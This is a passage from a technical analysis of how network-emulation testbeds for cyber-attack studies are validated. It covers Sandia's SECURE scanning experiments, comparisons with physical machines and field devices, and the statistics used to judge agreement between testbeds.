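An experimenter can test the baseline directly with the team's own method of halving the processor, running one copy with all the host's cores and again with half of them. Physicists often check a code similarly, by repeating a calculation on a finer grid to see whether the answer changes. If the two runs differ by too little to affect the decision at hand, processor time is probably not distorting the baseline. A scenario that already fills the host needs to be rerun with more processing power instead, on a larger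 machine or with a second one.

Adding resources does not always make a test more realistic. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found generous allocations helped AI coding agents solve test problems they had failed before. The right baseline is a host that gives each virtual machine the resources its real counterpart would have.

### How discarding runs can bias an estimate

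Deleting every run that an indicator flags and averaging the rest biases the result unless the flag is unrelated to how the run would have turned out on an adequate host. This bias is present even when every remaining run is free of artifacts.

Let Y be the result that a run would have on an adequate host. Let K be 1 if the analyst keeps the run and 0 if not, and let p be the share of runs kept. The expected result among the kept runs is

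E[Y | K = 1] = E[Y] + Cov(Y, K)/p

The second term is the bias, which is zero only if keeping a run is uncorrelated with its result. Suppose detection times average 40 seconds with a standard deviation of 6, and the analyst keeps 280 of 400 runs. If the correlation between detection time and being kept is −0.3, the kept runs average about 38.8 seconds. Their standard error is only 0.36 seconds, so the 95% confidence interval will usually miss the true average.

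The throughput indicator could easily produce such a correlation. A scan that happens to run slowly, even on an uncrowded host, generates less traffic per second and probably triggers the alarm later. Requiring a minimum throughput then removes late detections that belong in the results.

The bias can be large for an intrusion success rate. Suppose an attacker succeeds in half of all attempts, and that successful attackers raise the load by starting more programs on the machines they enter. If the load limit flags 40% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the kept runs contain 30 successes and 45 failures for every 100 attempts. The estimated success rate is then 40% instead of 50%.

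Tuning an indicator with the confusion matrix can make the results less accurate, because the matrix defines a valid run by its result. An indicator that matched those labels perfectly would remove both tails of a healthy distribution. For normally distributed results, this would reduce the standard deviation by 13%, from 6 seconds to 5.2 in the example. It would also discard the rare very early and very late alarms, which may be what a defender most needs to know about.

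Runs lost to technical faults raise the same problem. The scanning study lost 158 runs, or 4.9%, to corrupted or insufficient data. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI also ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a programming benchmark because of infrastructure trouble. An analyst can bound the effect on a success rate by counting all the missing runs first as failures and then as successes. If 5% of runs are missing and half of the others succeeded, the rate for the full set lies between 47.5% and 52.5%. An average detection time can't be bounded this way unless the experiment has a time limit.

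Preventing overload is safer than filtering out overloaded runs afterward. A team can use a study like Sandia's to find how many copies a host can take, stay well below that number, and keep every run that finishes. If the team still needs a filter, it should set the filter's limit before looking at the results, discard and repeat whole batches instead of single runs, and report the estimate both with and without the flagged runs. If the attack itself caused the high load, repeating the batch does not remove the bias, and the team needs a larger host.

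Slowing down the emulated clock is another option. Chen, Hu and Jin (2023), in *Enhancing Fidelity of P4-Based Network Emulation with a Lightweight Virtual Time System*, did this for networks of programmable switches running in Linux containers. The host gets more real time to do the work of each emulated second, so it can handle heavier loads accurately. Experiments take longer, though. At a quarter of normal speed, a ten-minute attack takes 40 minutes to run.

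## The same experiment on two emulation platforms

A larger host or a slower clock helps when an emulation is short of resources, but not when a quirk of the emulator distorts every run. An experimenter can look for such quirks by repeating the study on an emulator that works differently. Tarman, Rollins and colleagues did this with SECURE's scanning study in *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds* (2021). Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues had run the original at Sandia for *Cyber threat modeling and validation* (2020), and a group at Texas A&M University rebuilt it on its own testbed.

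### The two testbeds

Sandia used minimega, an open-source tool that builds networks of virtual machines. The whole network ran on one physical computer with 32 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Texas A&M used CORE, the Common Open Research Emulator, which represents each device as a container. All its containers ran inside a single virtual machine with 16 processors and 32 gigabytes of memory.

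Both teams ran the same versions of the scanner and the intrusion detector against the same mix of 24 devices. They tested every combination of attacker speed (fast or slow), scan order (fixed or random) and packet loss (none or 10%), which gave eight scenarios. Each team ran each scenario 100 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. The published comparison covers four of the scenarios, the deterministic and stochastic versions at each speed.

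The teams had no random seeds to fix, so they could not make runs at the two sites follow the same scan order and had to compare distributions.

### Missing details and a detector that kept running

Tarman and his colleagues call an experiment reproducible if different researchers can obtain its results independently, possibly with different tools. The original paper did not give enough detail for this. It did not specify which devices were vulnerable or exactly how to make the network drop packets. It also did not cover a fixed scan order, so the teams had to agree on one. Some details were still missing after Sandia shared its configuration files.

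The most serious problem was in the scripts that ran the trials. The detector counts refused connections over a sliding time window and raises an alarm when there are too many. If it keeps running between trials, refusals from one trial can count toward the alarm in the next, which would tend to trigger that alarm earlier. One team restarted the detector before every trial and the other did not. The results differed markedly, and the teams found the cause only after exchanging alarm logs and recordings of the network traffic. Once both restarted the detector, the results matched much more closely.

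The mistake could affect almost every trial at one site, and it was found only because the other testbed's operators happened to do things differently. In slides of the same title, Tarman, Swiler and colleagues (2021) advise removing the bugs on one platform before moving to another, and expect that teams will need to talk to each other however good the documentation is. They also recommend public repositories for experiment files. Shared files solve only part of the problem, because each testbed tends to have its own control software. In *The pos Experiment Controller*, Stubbe, Gallenmüller and Carle argue that this makes experiments harder to move and replicate.

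### Four measures of agreement

At each second of a scan, each site had 100 counts of the devices found so far, one from each replicate. Tarman and colleagues compared the two sets of counts in four ways. An invented example shows how the measures work. Suppose that after 20 seconds the runs at two sites have found these numbers of vulnerable devices:

| Vulnerable devices found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
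|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at site A | 25 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Runs at site B | 35 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Cumulative share, A | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Cumulative share, B | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The t-test compares averages. It divides the gap between them by the standard error of that gap:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / (s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and s is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. The averages are 1.15 and 1.00 devices and s is 0.93, so t is 1.14. The p-value is 0.26, so if the true averages were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

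The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares whole distributions. Let F(x) be the share of runs that found x devices or fewer. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

In the example D is 0.10, the gap at zero devices. Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues (2023), in *Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed*, a later paper by the same teams, give the usual rule for n and m runs. The test rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions at significance level α if

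D > √(−ln(α/2) × (1 + m/n) / (2m))

With 100 runs at each site and α at 5%, the limit is 0.192. The sites in the example pass easily, with a p-value of about 0.7.

The area metric adds up all the gaps instead of taking the largest:

A = Σ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| Δx

where Δx is the step between values, here one device. The result is 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15 devices. It has the same units as the measurement, which makes it easy to relate to the experiment, but it comes with no standard limit for what counts as close.

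Simpson, Seshadhri and McGregor (2015), in *Catching the head, tail, and everything in between*, devised the relative Hausdorff distance to compare how many connections the nodes of large networks have. It tolerates errors in both directions, along the horizontal axis as well as the vertical. Let G(d) be the number of runs that found at least d devices. The distance is the smallest ε for which every d on one curve has a partner d′ on the other, with

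(1 − ε)d ≤ d′ ≤ (1 + ε)d and |G₁(d) − G₂(d′)| ≤ εG₁(d)

and for which the same holds with the sites exchanged. (The 2021 paper misprints the range for d′.) In the example, 30 runs at site A and 25 at site B found at least two devices. The gap of 5 is 20% of 25, no other point needs a larger tolerance, and the distance is 0.20.

### Why the teams kept two of them

Tarman and colleagues found that the relative Hausdorff distance tended to jump, often straight to 1, as soon as the two curves became offset. The same thing happens in the example if one of the ten runs at site B that found three devices finds all four instead. G(4) is then 1 at site B and 0 at site A, no nearby point matches better, and the distance rises from 0.20 to 1. D does not change, and the area rises only to 0.16.

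*A linear-time algorithm and analysis of graph Relative Hausdorff distance* (Aksoy, Nowak and Young, 2019) describes the same weakness in networks, where removing a single connection can produce a distance of 1. The paper uses a smoothed version of the distance that joins the points with straight lines. In the example, the smoothed distance is 0.13 with or without the extra device. But the paper also proves that the smoothed version violates the triangle inequality, so testbed A may be far from testbed C even if both are close to testbed B.

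The teams' case against the t-test is weaker. They objected that it compares only averages, and that the average and variance can both shift when a few runs find one more device. Its p-values fluctuated more than those of the KS test. But with 100 runs, the average of a count between zero and eight is roughly normally distributed, and part of the fluctuation probably reflects the t-test's greater sensitivity. In the example, the same data give a p-value of 0.26 on one test and 0.7 on the other.

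They kept the KS test because it offers an accepted threshold, and the area metric because it picks up small differences that the KS test misses. But the area can't be negative, so chance alone makes it positive. If both sites in the example drew their runs from the same population, the area would still average about 0.14 devices, so the observed 0.15 is hardly evidence that the sites differ. In *On the Failure of the Area Metric for Validation Exercises of Stochastic Simulations*, Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) criticize the metric for another reason, which is that its value depends on the shapes of the two distributions. The area equals the gap between the averages when the cumulative curves do not cross and is larger when they do, so two testbeds with equal averages but different scatter will have a positive area.

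### How well the scans matched

In the deterministic version, the two sites found the same number of devices at every second, at both attacker speeds. All four measures showed perfect agreement, and Pinar and colleagues conclude that Texas A&M had set up the experiment correctly. The result is convincing as a check on the setup but weaker as a check on timing, because the teams compared the counts once per second and a delay of a few milliseconds would rarely change them.

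With random scan orders and lost packets, the average curves were similar but no longer identical. They matched better for the fast scan than for the slow one, which Tarman and colleagues attribute to the fast scan's shorter duration giving the runs less time to diverge. According to Huang and colleagues, the average number of devices found in the slow scan differed between the platforms by up to 0.2.

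A gap of this size does not require any difference between the emulators. Halfway through a random scan, when the attacker has probed 12 of the 24 devices, the number of vulnerable devices found averages 2. If no packets are lost, its variance is

12 × (4/24) × (20/24) × (12/23) = 0.87

The gap between two averages of 100 runs then has a standard error of 0.13. The largest gap during the scan, which lasted minutes, was 0.2, or only 1.5 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval around that gap runs from about −0.06 to 0.46, so the data are compatible with no difference between the platforms, but also with a real difference of nearly half a device out of four.

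### Milliseconds that fail, tens of seconds that pass

The teams also used the KS test to compare the times of the first alarm. In the fast deterministic scenario, where the device counts had matched perfectly, the alarm times differed by milliseconds, but the p-value was 0. In the slow stochastic scenario, where the counts had varied most, the alarm times differed by tens of seconds, but the p-value was 0.155, so the test did not reject equality.

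This happens because the KS test uses only the order of the results. Suppose all 100 alarms at one site come between 12.000 and 12.003 seconds and all 100 at the other come between 12.005 and 12.008. At 12.004 seconds, every run at the first site has raised an alarm and none at the second has, so D is 1, its highest possible value. D would still be 1 if the differences were hours instead of milliseconds. In the slow scenario, the times at each site were so scattered that the two distributions overlapped, which kept D low.

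However, with 100 runs on each side, a p-value of 0.155 corresponds to a D of 0.16, so at some moment in the scan the share of runs in which the defender had received an alarm differed between the platforms by 16 percentage points. This gap could matter a great deal to anyone estimating the probability of catching an intruder in time, though it may be due to chance. The gap of a few milliseconds is certainly real but too small to matter to a defender.

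Tarman and colleagues rightly conclude that the choice of measure depends on the question and that analysts should also set thresholds for absolute differences. Maupin, Swiler and Porter similarly warn in *Validation metrics for deterministic and probabilistic data* that measures for comparing probabilistic data are harder to interpret than some older ones that have a direct physical meaning.

### Why a high p-value does not establish agreement

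Pinar and colleagues nevertheless read p-values above 0.05 as good agreement. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the distributions are equal, so it can't be evidence that they are. Like Tukey's test, the KS test finds fewer differences when there are fewer runs. With ten runs at each site, the limit for D rises from 0.192 to about 0.6, and two quite different testbeds would pass. The limit falls to 0.019 with 10,000 runs at each site, so testbeds could fail over differences too small to matter in practice.

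Even with 100 runs, large differences go undetected. Suppose an attack succeeds in 50% of attempts on one testbed and 60% on the other. D is then the gap between the two observed success rates, and it will exceed 0.192 in only about 9% of comparisons.

The test is even more lenient with discrete data. The usual limit on D, the largest gap between the curves, assumes a continuous quantity, for which the curves can differ at a great many points. They can differ at only four points for a count of vulnerable devices and at one for a yes-or-no outcome, so large gaps arise by chance less often than the formula assumes. If both testbeds have a true success rate of 50%, a test that should raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons does so in about 0.6%. With 100 runs per site, a D of 0.05 already gives a p-value that rounds to 1.00, though the teams' slides list a p-value of 1 as the sign of identical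 distributions.

A permutation test corrects the leniency. The analyst pools the 200 runs, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 100, and counts how often D is at least as large as the observed value. This gives a valid p-value for discrete data, but it is still a test for a difference.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter, and takes as the starting hypothesis that the testbeds differ by at least that much:

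|μ₁ − μ₂| ≥ δ

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true averages. The data have to overturn this hypothesis. In the common version, called two one-sided tests, the analyst checks separately that the difference is below δ and above −δ, each at the 5% level. That amounts to asking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

The following figures are invented, but the first two rows resemble the two alarm-time results. The margin is 5 seconds.

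| Runs per testbed | Standard deviation | Gap between averages | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 5 milliseconds | 4.8 to 5.2 milliseconds | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 20 seconds | 3 seconds | −1.7 to 7.7 seconds | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 3 seconds | 1.5 to 4.5 seconds | Yes | Yes |

A test for a difference is misleading only in the second row, where it would pass the testbeds even though the experiment is too small to establish whether they are equivalent. More runs can settle this, and the team can calculate beforehand how many it needs. If the testbeds truly have the same average, a 90% chance of confirming equivalence requires about 2s²(1.645 + 1.645)²/δ² runs on each, where s is the standard deviation. For s of 20 seconds and δ of 5 seconds, this is 346 runs on each testbed.

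Comparing success rates also takes many runs. With 100 attempts on each testbed and a success rate near 50%, the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends 11.6 percentage points either side of the observed gap. Even if both testbeds recorded exactly 50 successes, that would not establish that their true success rates are within 10 points of each other.

The margin has to depend on how the result will be used. Tarman and colleagues ask in their slides whether the differences they found are acceptable in a model of a larger attack, which suggests setting the margin by finding out how far the alarm time can move before the outcome of the whole attack changes noticeably. The team should do this before it sees the data, because it is easy to choose a margin afterward that the result satisfies.

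### Errors that both emulators share

Suppose both platforms delay every alarm by an amount c, and each adds an error of its own, e₁ or e₂. The gap between their averages estimates

(c + e₁) − (c + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

and c drops out, so a second emulator is no better than extra replicates at revealing it.

The Sandia and Texas A&M testbeds ran the same scanner and detector in the same fictional network, dropped packets by the same mechanism, and represented a vulnerable device only as an open port. One of the two groups processed the data from both. The teams also corrected their setups until the results matched, which removes errors that cause disagreement but not errors that both sites share. Tarman and colleagues therefore say that their comparison is not validation in the strict sense. Pinar and colleagues are less careful in the project's handbook, where they treat Sandia's emulation as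 the benchmark and describe the Texas A&M results as validated against it.

If a difference had remained, it would have been hard to explain, because the sites differed in their hardware, scripts and staff as well as in whether they used virtual machines or containers. Thorpe and colleagues had found marked differences even between hosts that should have performed alike. Two platforms are also too few to estimate well how much emulators vary in general. If platform errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation, based on two platforms, runs from a little under half the estimate to about 32 times it.

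## Emulated networks compared with physical machines

Two emulators can agree and still share an error, because both replace hardware with software. Repeating an experiment on physical machines can expose such errors. Jonathan Crussell and his colleagues made Sandia's largest comparison of this kind in a project separate from SECURE. They began the project in about 2016 and summarized it in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Emulations* (Crussell, Brown and colleagues, 2019). Earlier research had established that virtual machines have slower networks than physical ones. Crussell's team wanted to know whether they also behave differently.

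### The web server experiments

*Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds* (Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, 2019) reports on more than 10,000 experiments run on three clusters. The team processed over half a petabyte of data, about 50 gigabytes per run. In the workload, one machine repeatedly requested a page from a web server on another. No request depended on the one before, which made it easier to trace differences to the testbed.

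The main results are in *Virtually the Same* (Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, 2019). The team varied the page size, link speed and virtual network card, and repeated each experiment ten times. Each run lasted 90 seconds or until the client had made 500,000 requests. Of the two cards, e1000 imitates a real model and is the default in minimega, while virtio has no physical counterpart and is usually faster.

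The researchers took measurements at three levels. At the application level, they counted completed requests per second. At the operating-system level, they recorded system calls, including the "read" calls that a program uses to collect incoming data. At the network level, they recorded packets and jitter, the variation in how long packets take to arrive. They divided the call and packet counts by the number of completed requests to compare fast testbeds with slow ones. They called two averages similar if they differed by no more than 10%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

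| Measurement | Page size, link speed (gigabits per second) | Physical | e1000 | virtio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 500 bytes, 1 | 14,420 | 6,476 (−55%) | 13,590 (−6%) |
| Requests per second | 1 megabyte, 1 | 112 | 113 (+1%) | 113 (+1%) |
| Requests per second | 1 megabyte, 10 | 638 | 144 (−77%) | 590 (−8%) |
| Requests per second | 16 megabytes, 10 | 50.0 | 13.2 (−74%) | 44.5 (−11%) |
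| Read calls per request | 1 megabyte, 1 | 547 | 395 (−28%) | 325 (−41%) |
| Read calls per request | 1 megabyte, 10 | 260 | 342 (+31%) | 276 (+6%) |
| Packets per request | 1 megabyte, 1 | 67.7 | 105.7 (+56%) | 77.3 (+14%) |
| Jitter (milliseconds) | 1 megabyte, 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 (−17%) | 0.16 (−45%) |

For requests per second, virtio met the 10% threshold in five of the six combinations of page size and link speed. The near-perfect match for the one-megabyte page on the slower link is weak evidence, because any computer fast enough to fill the link would have had the same result. Sending 112 such pages a second takes about 0.9 gigabits per second, which nearly filled it. On the faster link, the virtio gap grew to 8% and the e1000 result fell sharply.

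Crussell and colleagues traced the e1000 problem to stalls lasting multiples of 13 seconds. The client had acknowledged the data, but the server behaved as if it had received no acknowledgment until the operating system reset the virtual card. Such resets usually point to a bug in the card's driver. The stalls were an emulation artifact that came from a default setting many users never change.

Another setting, offloading, had an equally large effect. With offloading on, as it normally is, the operating system hands large blocks of data to the network card, which splits them into packets. *Virtually the Same* (Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, 2017), an early presentation, compares tests with offloading on and off. Turning it off made almost no difference to the physical machines, which went from 879 completed transactions to 883, but virtual machines using e1000 fell from 914 to 282.

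Physical machines can also differ more from one another than from an emulation. The physical machines tested made 547 read calls per request with their slower network card and 260 with their faster one, while the gap between physical and virtual machines on the faster link was 6%.

The recordings show between 68 and 106 packets for a one-megabyte page, which would need nearly 700 at the usual packet size of about 1,500 bytes. The recorder evidently captured the data in large blocks, before a network card had split them. Inside a virtual network the blocks may never be split, so a detector there may receive fewer and larger packets than it would on a real network. This difference could change the number of alarms even when every web page arrives normally, because the detector in SECURE's command-and-control study lets traffic through uninspected when the traffic exceeds its capacity.

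No virtual network card was the most realistic on every measure. Virtio came closer to the physical machines in speed, but e1000 came closer in jitter at every page size. Virtio's jitter was 43% to 62% lower than that of the physical machines. An experimenter who studies timing might reasonably choose e1000, even though it is slower.

The physical tests also used older computers with 24 logical cores, while the virtual machines ran on newer hosts with 64. The differences in the table therefore reflect both virtualization and hardware, and the newer processors may have hidden some of the slowdown from virtualization.

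### Comparing the order of system calls

The sequence of a program's system calls records what the program did. Crussell's team turned each sequence into a Markov chain, a diagram with a point for each kind of call and arrows weighted by the probability that one call directly follows another. If a program makes 100 read calls and follows 75 of them with another read and 25 with a close, the arrow from "read" to itself has a weight of 0.75 and the arrow from "read" to "close" has a weight of 0.25. Because the weights are proportions, the team could compare long runs with short ones.

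The team built chains for the 500-byte page on the slower link, with a single client thread. After it removed arrows with weights below 0.001, the client's chains had the same arrows and nearly the same weights on physical and virtual machines. The server's chains differed in up to 22% of their arrows.

A chain also assigns a probability to any sequence of calls c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, which is the product of the weights along the way:

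P = w(c₁, c₂) × w(c₂, c₃) × … × w(cₙ₋₁, cₙ)

If the sequence contains a step that the chain lacks, P is zero. The researchers built ten chains from ten physical runs and tested ten sequences from each testbed against every chain, or 100 tests per testbed. They found 32 missing steps for sequences from physical machines and 26 for each kind of virtual machine. They found none after the first million calls, when the programs had finished starting up. By this measure, virtual runs differed from the physical runs no more than other physical runs did.

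On average, each call in the virtio sequences was roughly 4% less probable than in the physical ones, and each call in the e1000 sequences was 0.6% more probable. Over two million calls, these small differences compound, making the virtio sequences less probable by a factor of about 10³³²⁸⁸ and the e1000 sequences more probable by a factor of about 10⁵⁵³¹.

A sequence can also have a higher probability without resembling the physical machine more closely. Suppose a physical machine follows call A with B 60% of the time and with C 40% of the time. A sequence that always chooses B has a probability of 0.6 per step, but one that matches the machine's 60/40 split averages only 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4, or 0.51. This may be how e1000 outscored the physical machines on their own chains. Crussell and colleagues suspect the cause is that each step in the chain depends only on the previous call. When they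 made each step depend on the previous two calls, the physical sequences usually became more likely than those from e1000, but so many tests hit impossible steps that few probabilities were left to average. Comparing the chains' weights directly would avoid the problem.

### How the measuring tools changed the results

Recording every system call and packet slows a computer down, and here it slowed the two testbeds unequally. On the physical testbed, the packet recorder ran on the machine under test. For virtual machines, it ran outside them, on the host. If the tools slow the physical machine by a share a and the virtual one by a share b, the measured ratio of virtual to physical speed is

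R(1 − b)/(1 − a)

where R is the ratio without the tools. For the 500-byte page on the slower link, a was 12.4% and b was 5.4%, so a virtio shortfall of 13% appeared to be only 6%. The distortion was greater for the 16-megabyte page on the faster link. With the tools running, virtio was 11% slower than the physical machines. Without them, it completed 42.0 requests per second against 60.1, a shortfall of 30%.

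Without the measurement tools, neither shortfall meets the 10% threshold. The conclusion that the virtual testbed was reasonably close to the physical one therefore depends partly on tools that reduced the physical machines' performance. A team that compares testbeds should repeat at least some runs with as little measurement as possible.

The tools caused other problems. Crussell and colleagues found that the program that recorded system calls lost events when many containers were running, which corrupted the results. A rare bug in minimega's packet recorder, which had never appeared in smaller studies, crashed the whole emulator. Some experiments left traces behind for the next one, and virtual machines that did not shut down cleanly sometimes damaged their data. But the team needed its detailed recordings to explain the 13-second stalls.

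With so much data, tiny differences became statistically significant, such as the one between 112 and 113 requests per second in the table. The team also collected 78 statistics for each connection. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about four false differences even if the testbeds were identical.

Crussell and colleagues add that most measurements varied so little between runs that this kind of work may not need many repeats. That may be true of a steady web workload, but not of every measurement they made. For the 16-megabyte page, the virtio machines averaged 1,087 packets per request with a standard deviation of 706. If that is the variation between runs, ten runs give a standard error of 223, and the apparent 30% excess over the physical machines could easily be due to chance.

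### SECURE's cluster nodes and field devices

SECURE made two comparisons of its own with physical machines, both using the scanning study. In the first, the team ran the study on physical nodes of a Sandia computing cluster and compared the results with those from minimega. Pinar and colleagues report that the results agreed very well, in part because the physical and virtual machines ran exactly the same operating systems. This comparison isolates the effect of virtualization, but a cluster node is not much like the equipment in a substation. Field devices have less processing power and run their own software, so they might respond to a scan later or differently.

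The second comparison therefore used real field devices at Texas A&M's Resilient Energy Systems Lab. Huang and colleagues describe a testbed in which the four vulnerable devices were one automation controller and three protective relays, which disconnect equipment when they detect a fault. The other twenty devices were containers in CORE, the emulator Texas A&M had used in the earlier comparison. The scanner and the detector ran on two laptops, connected through a physical switch.

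For each scenario, the teams compared 1,000 emulated trials with 1,000 trials on physical machines. A trial took three minutes for a fast scan and five for a slow one, so the physical lab needed about 11 days of continuous running for the four scenarios in the published comparison. Researchers can shorten the emulated part of such a study by running copies of the network in parallel, but a lab with one set of devices has to run its trials one after another.

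At first, the real devices did not respond to the scanner because they accepted connections only from the control center's controller. The Texas team added the scanner to the devices' list of approved machines, but a real attacker would have had to impersonate the controller. The two testbeds therefore agreed only after the researchers had changed the physical devices to match the emulation. This change is acceptable in a test of how quickly the devices respond, but without it, this attacker would have found no vulnerable devices in the physical lab instead of four.

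The switch initially copied each packet to the detector twice, doubling the number of alarms until the team fixed the problem. The original emulation dropped packets on every machine, but the researchers could not configure the relays and controller to do this, so they dropped packets only on the scanner's laptop. If both ends of an exchange drop 10% of packets, 19% of exchanges fail, compared with 10% if only one end does. The device counts agreed anyway, perhaps because the scanner repeats unanswered probes.

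With a fixed scan order and no packet loss, scans of the emulated network and the physical machines had found the same number of devices at every second. With a random order and lost packets, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test showed no significant difference at any point. This does not establish that the two are equal, but 1,000 runs considerably limit how much they could differ. In the slow random scan, the p-values for vulnerable devices stayed above about 0.4, which with this many runs means the two cumulative curves were never more than about 4 percentage points apart. The 90% confidence interval for such a gap extends at most 3.7 points either side, so the data support equivalence within about 8 points at any single moment.

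To see how stable the p-values were, Huang and colleagues drew 500 new samples of 1,000 runs from each dataset, with replacement, and repeated the test. In the fast random scan, the lowest 5% of p-values fell below 0.05 and sometimes came close to zero, while the average and the median stayed high. They read this as strong support for agreement. But resampling adds the sampling error a second time. Even if two testbeds are identical, an ordinary test of averages on such resamples gives a p-value below 0.05 about 17% of the time. The low p-values therefore don't indicate that the testbeds disagree, but the high ones are little evidence that they agree. A confidence interval for the difference between the testbeds would have been more useful.

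Huang and colleagues also varied the number of emulated runs from 100 upward. Between 60 and 120 seconds into the slow scan, larger samples tended to give lower p-values. They attribute this to the small number of possible device counts, but a small real difference between the testbeds would produce the same pattern, because more runs make such a difference easier to detect.

The published statistics cover how many devices the scanner found, but not when the detector raised its first alarm. In the earlier comparison of two emulators, alarm times differed even where device counts matched perfectly, so the agreement on counts does not show that alarm times also agree.

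### Hierarchical validation

In the project's handbook, Pinar and colleagues recommend validating in stages, which they draw as a pyramid. The individual steps of an attack, from reconnaissance to maintaining access, form the base. Groups of steps, such as delivering malware, exploiting a weakness and taking control, sit above them, and the full attack is at the top.

A team starts at the lowest level, with single steps, because these are cheaper to reproduce on physical equipment and their errors are easier to trace. It also needs the higher levels because small errors can accumulate. If an attack has seven steps and the emulation overstates the chance of success at each by 10% of its true value, the estimate for the whole attack is too high by a factor of 1.1⁷, or about 1.95. Steps can also affect each other, for instance when traffic from one makes another harder to detect.

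SECURE reached only the lowest level of the pyramid, and only for scanning, the one step it compared with physical equipment. It checked the command-and-control emulation against a mathematical model of the same process. The team then estimated the full attack, at the top of the pyramid, by linking the steps mathematically, with some probabilities from experiments and others from published evaluations or expert judgment. Linking the steps this way does not validate the estimate.

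### From matching components to a real network

Suppose a researcher wants to conclude from these comparisons that a slow scan of a real utility would usually find the vulnerable devices before anyone noticed. The argument needs five premises:

1. Under the tested conditions, the emulated components give the same results as physical ones.
2. The conclusion depends only on the quantities that the researchers compared.
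3. The agreement extends to untested conditions, such as heavier traffic or newer software.
4. Connecting the components introduces no errors that were absent from tests of single steps.
5. The emulated scenario includes everything on the real network that would change the outcome.

The evidence that emulated networks and physical machines agree under the tested conditions is good in the scanning study and mixed for the web server. But the conclusion also depends partly on when the defender notices the attacker, and the comparison with field devices doesn't cover this because it looks only at what the attacker finds.

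An emulation that agrees with physical machines under one set of conditions may not agree under others. The e1000 card matched the physical machines to within 1% for a one-megabyte page on a slow link but was 77% too slow for the same page on a fast one. A team that tested only the slow link would have missed this error. Differences between real networks can matter as much, as Stickland and colleagues found when they enlarged their emulated I2P network.

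SECURE has no physical test of connected steps. The weakest claim is that the scenario includes everything relevant, because the Texas researchers found a counterexample. The emulation correctly reproduced a vulnerable device's response but omitted the list of approved machines, which would have prevented that response.

Someone who is 90% confident in each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be 59% confident that all five hold. If one fails, the conclusion could still be true, but the comparisons would no longer support it.

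To estimate the difference between two conditions, a researcher has to assume only that the emulation's error is the same in both. For example, if the emulation delays every alarm by 5 seconds, it still gives the right difference in alarm time between a fast scan and a slow one. The e1000 results show that this assumption can also be false.

### Objections and the Sandia team's answers

Neither the emulation nor the Texas lab had real users or operators. A dispatcher might notice odd behavior before the detector did, or might ignore the alarm, and employees produce irregular traffic that can hide an attack or trigger false alarms. Adding real relays does not reproduce this human behavior. Leaving it out is a serious problem when estimating whether a defender would stop an attack, but less of one when estimating how fast a scanner gets answers.

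Huang and colleagues had few physical devices, so they used them for the four vulnerable ones, where they expected the most significant behavior. That was sensible, but the closed and silent devices remained emulated, and all the physical ones came from a single manufacturer. Good agreement for these devices is not strong evidence about another manufacturer's equipment.

Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot (2017) argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that scientists should judge a model by how accurate its predictions are, not by how reasonable its assumptions appear. Ignoring air resistance is fine for a falling brick but not for a feather, and only measurement can show which case applies. By this standard, an emulation that runs real software on realistic virtual machines still needs its predictions tested. They also point out that no one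 can refute a claim that an approximation is "good enough" unless the person making it commits to an explicit test.

In a paper that predates SECURE, they criticize security researchers for treating mathematical guarantees as properties of real systems. That criticism applies directly to SECURE's final report, which says that the program's algorithms give "provably accurate results" and that the team can therefore objectively quantify security. A proof that an algorithm finds the worst attack in a model does not show that the model resembles the utility.

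Herley and van Oorschot think security can be studied scientifically. They reject the argument that adaptive opponents and rapidly changing technology make the field an exception, since biologists also study systems with adversaries. They object to claims that go beyond what the tests support, and SECURE's researchers were often more careful about this than their summary suggests. Pinar and colleagues acknowledge that the Texas testbed was not purely physical, but argue that its real devices represented the most important components. They also define validation as adequacy for a particular use, which is a much narrower claim than saying an emulation is realistic in general.

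Huang and colleagues add that the minimega results differed from the field-device results about as much as they had from the earlier container emulation, and they treat the comparisons as a partial cross-check. This is some evidence against errors specific to minimega, but weaker evidence against errors that emulators share, because 20 of the 24 devices in the lab were themselves containers. Huang and colleagues expect the method to work for other kinds of attack, but acknowledge that greater variability will make controlled studies harder and that even this one took substantial expert effort.

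Stickland and colleagues compared their prediction for the live I2P network with a real measurement, which is the closest the companion project came to the test that Herley and van Oorschot ask for. But the measurement was already years old, and the prediction interval was so wide that the comparison was unlikely to prove the emulation wrong. A more demanding test would be to publish a prediction with a narrow interval for a utility's own security exercise before the exercise takes place.

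## Fast mathematical models checked against emulation

An emulation runs in real time, so better hardware can run more copies at once but can't shorten a single run. Unlike a simulator, a virtual machine can't skip the idle time between events. Each run in SECURE's command-and-control study took 162 seconds. Trying only two values of each of the study's 12 uncertain inputs gives 4,096 combinations, and running each combination ten times on one copy of the network would take 77 days.

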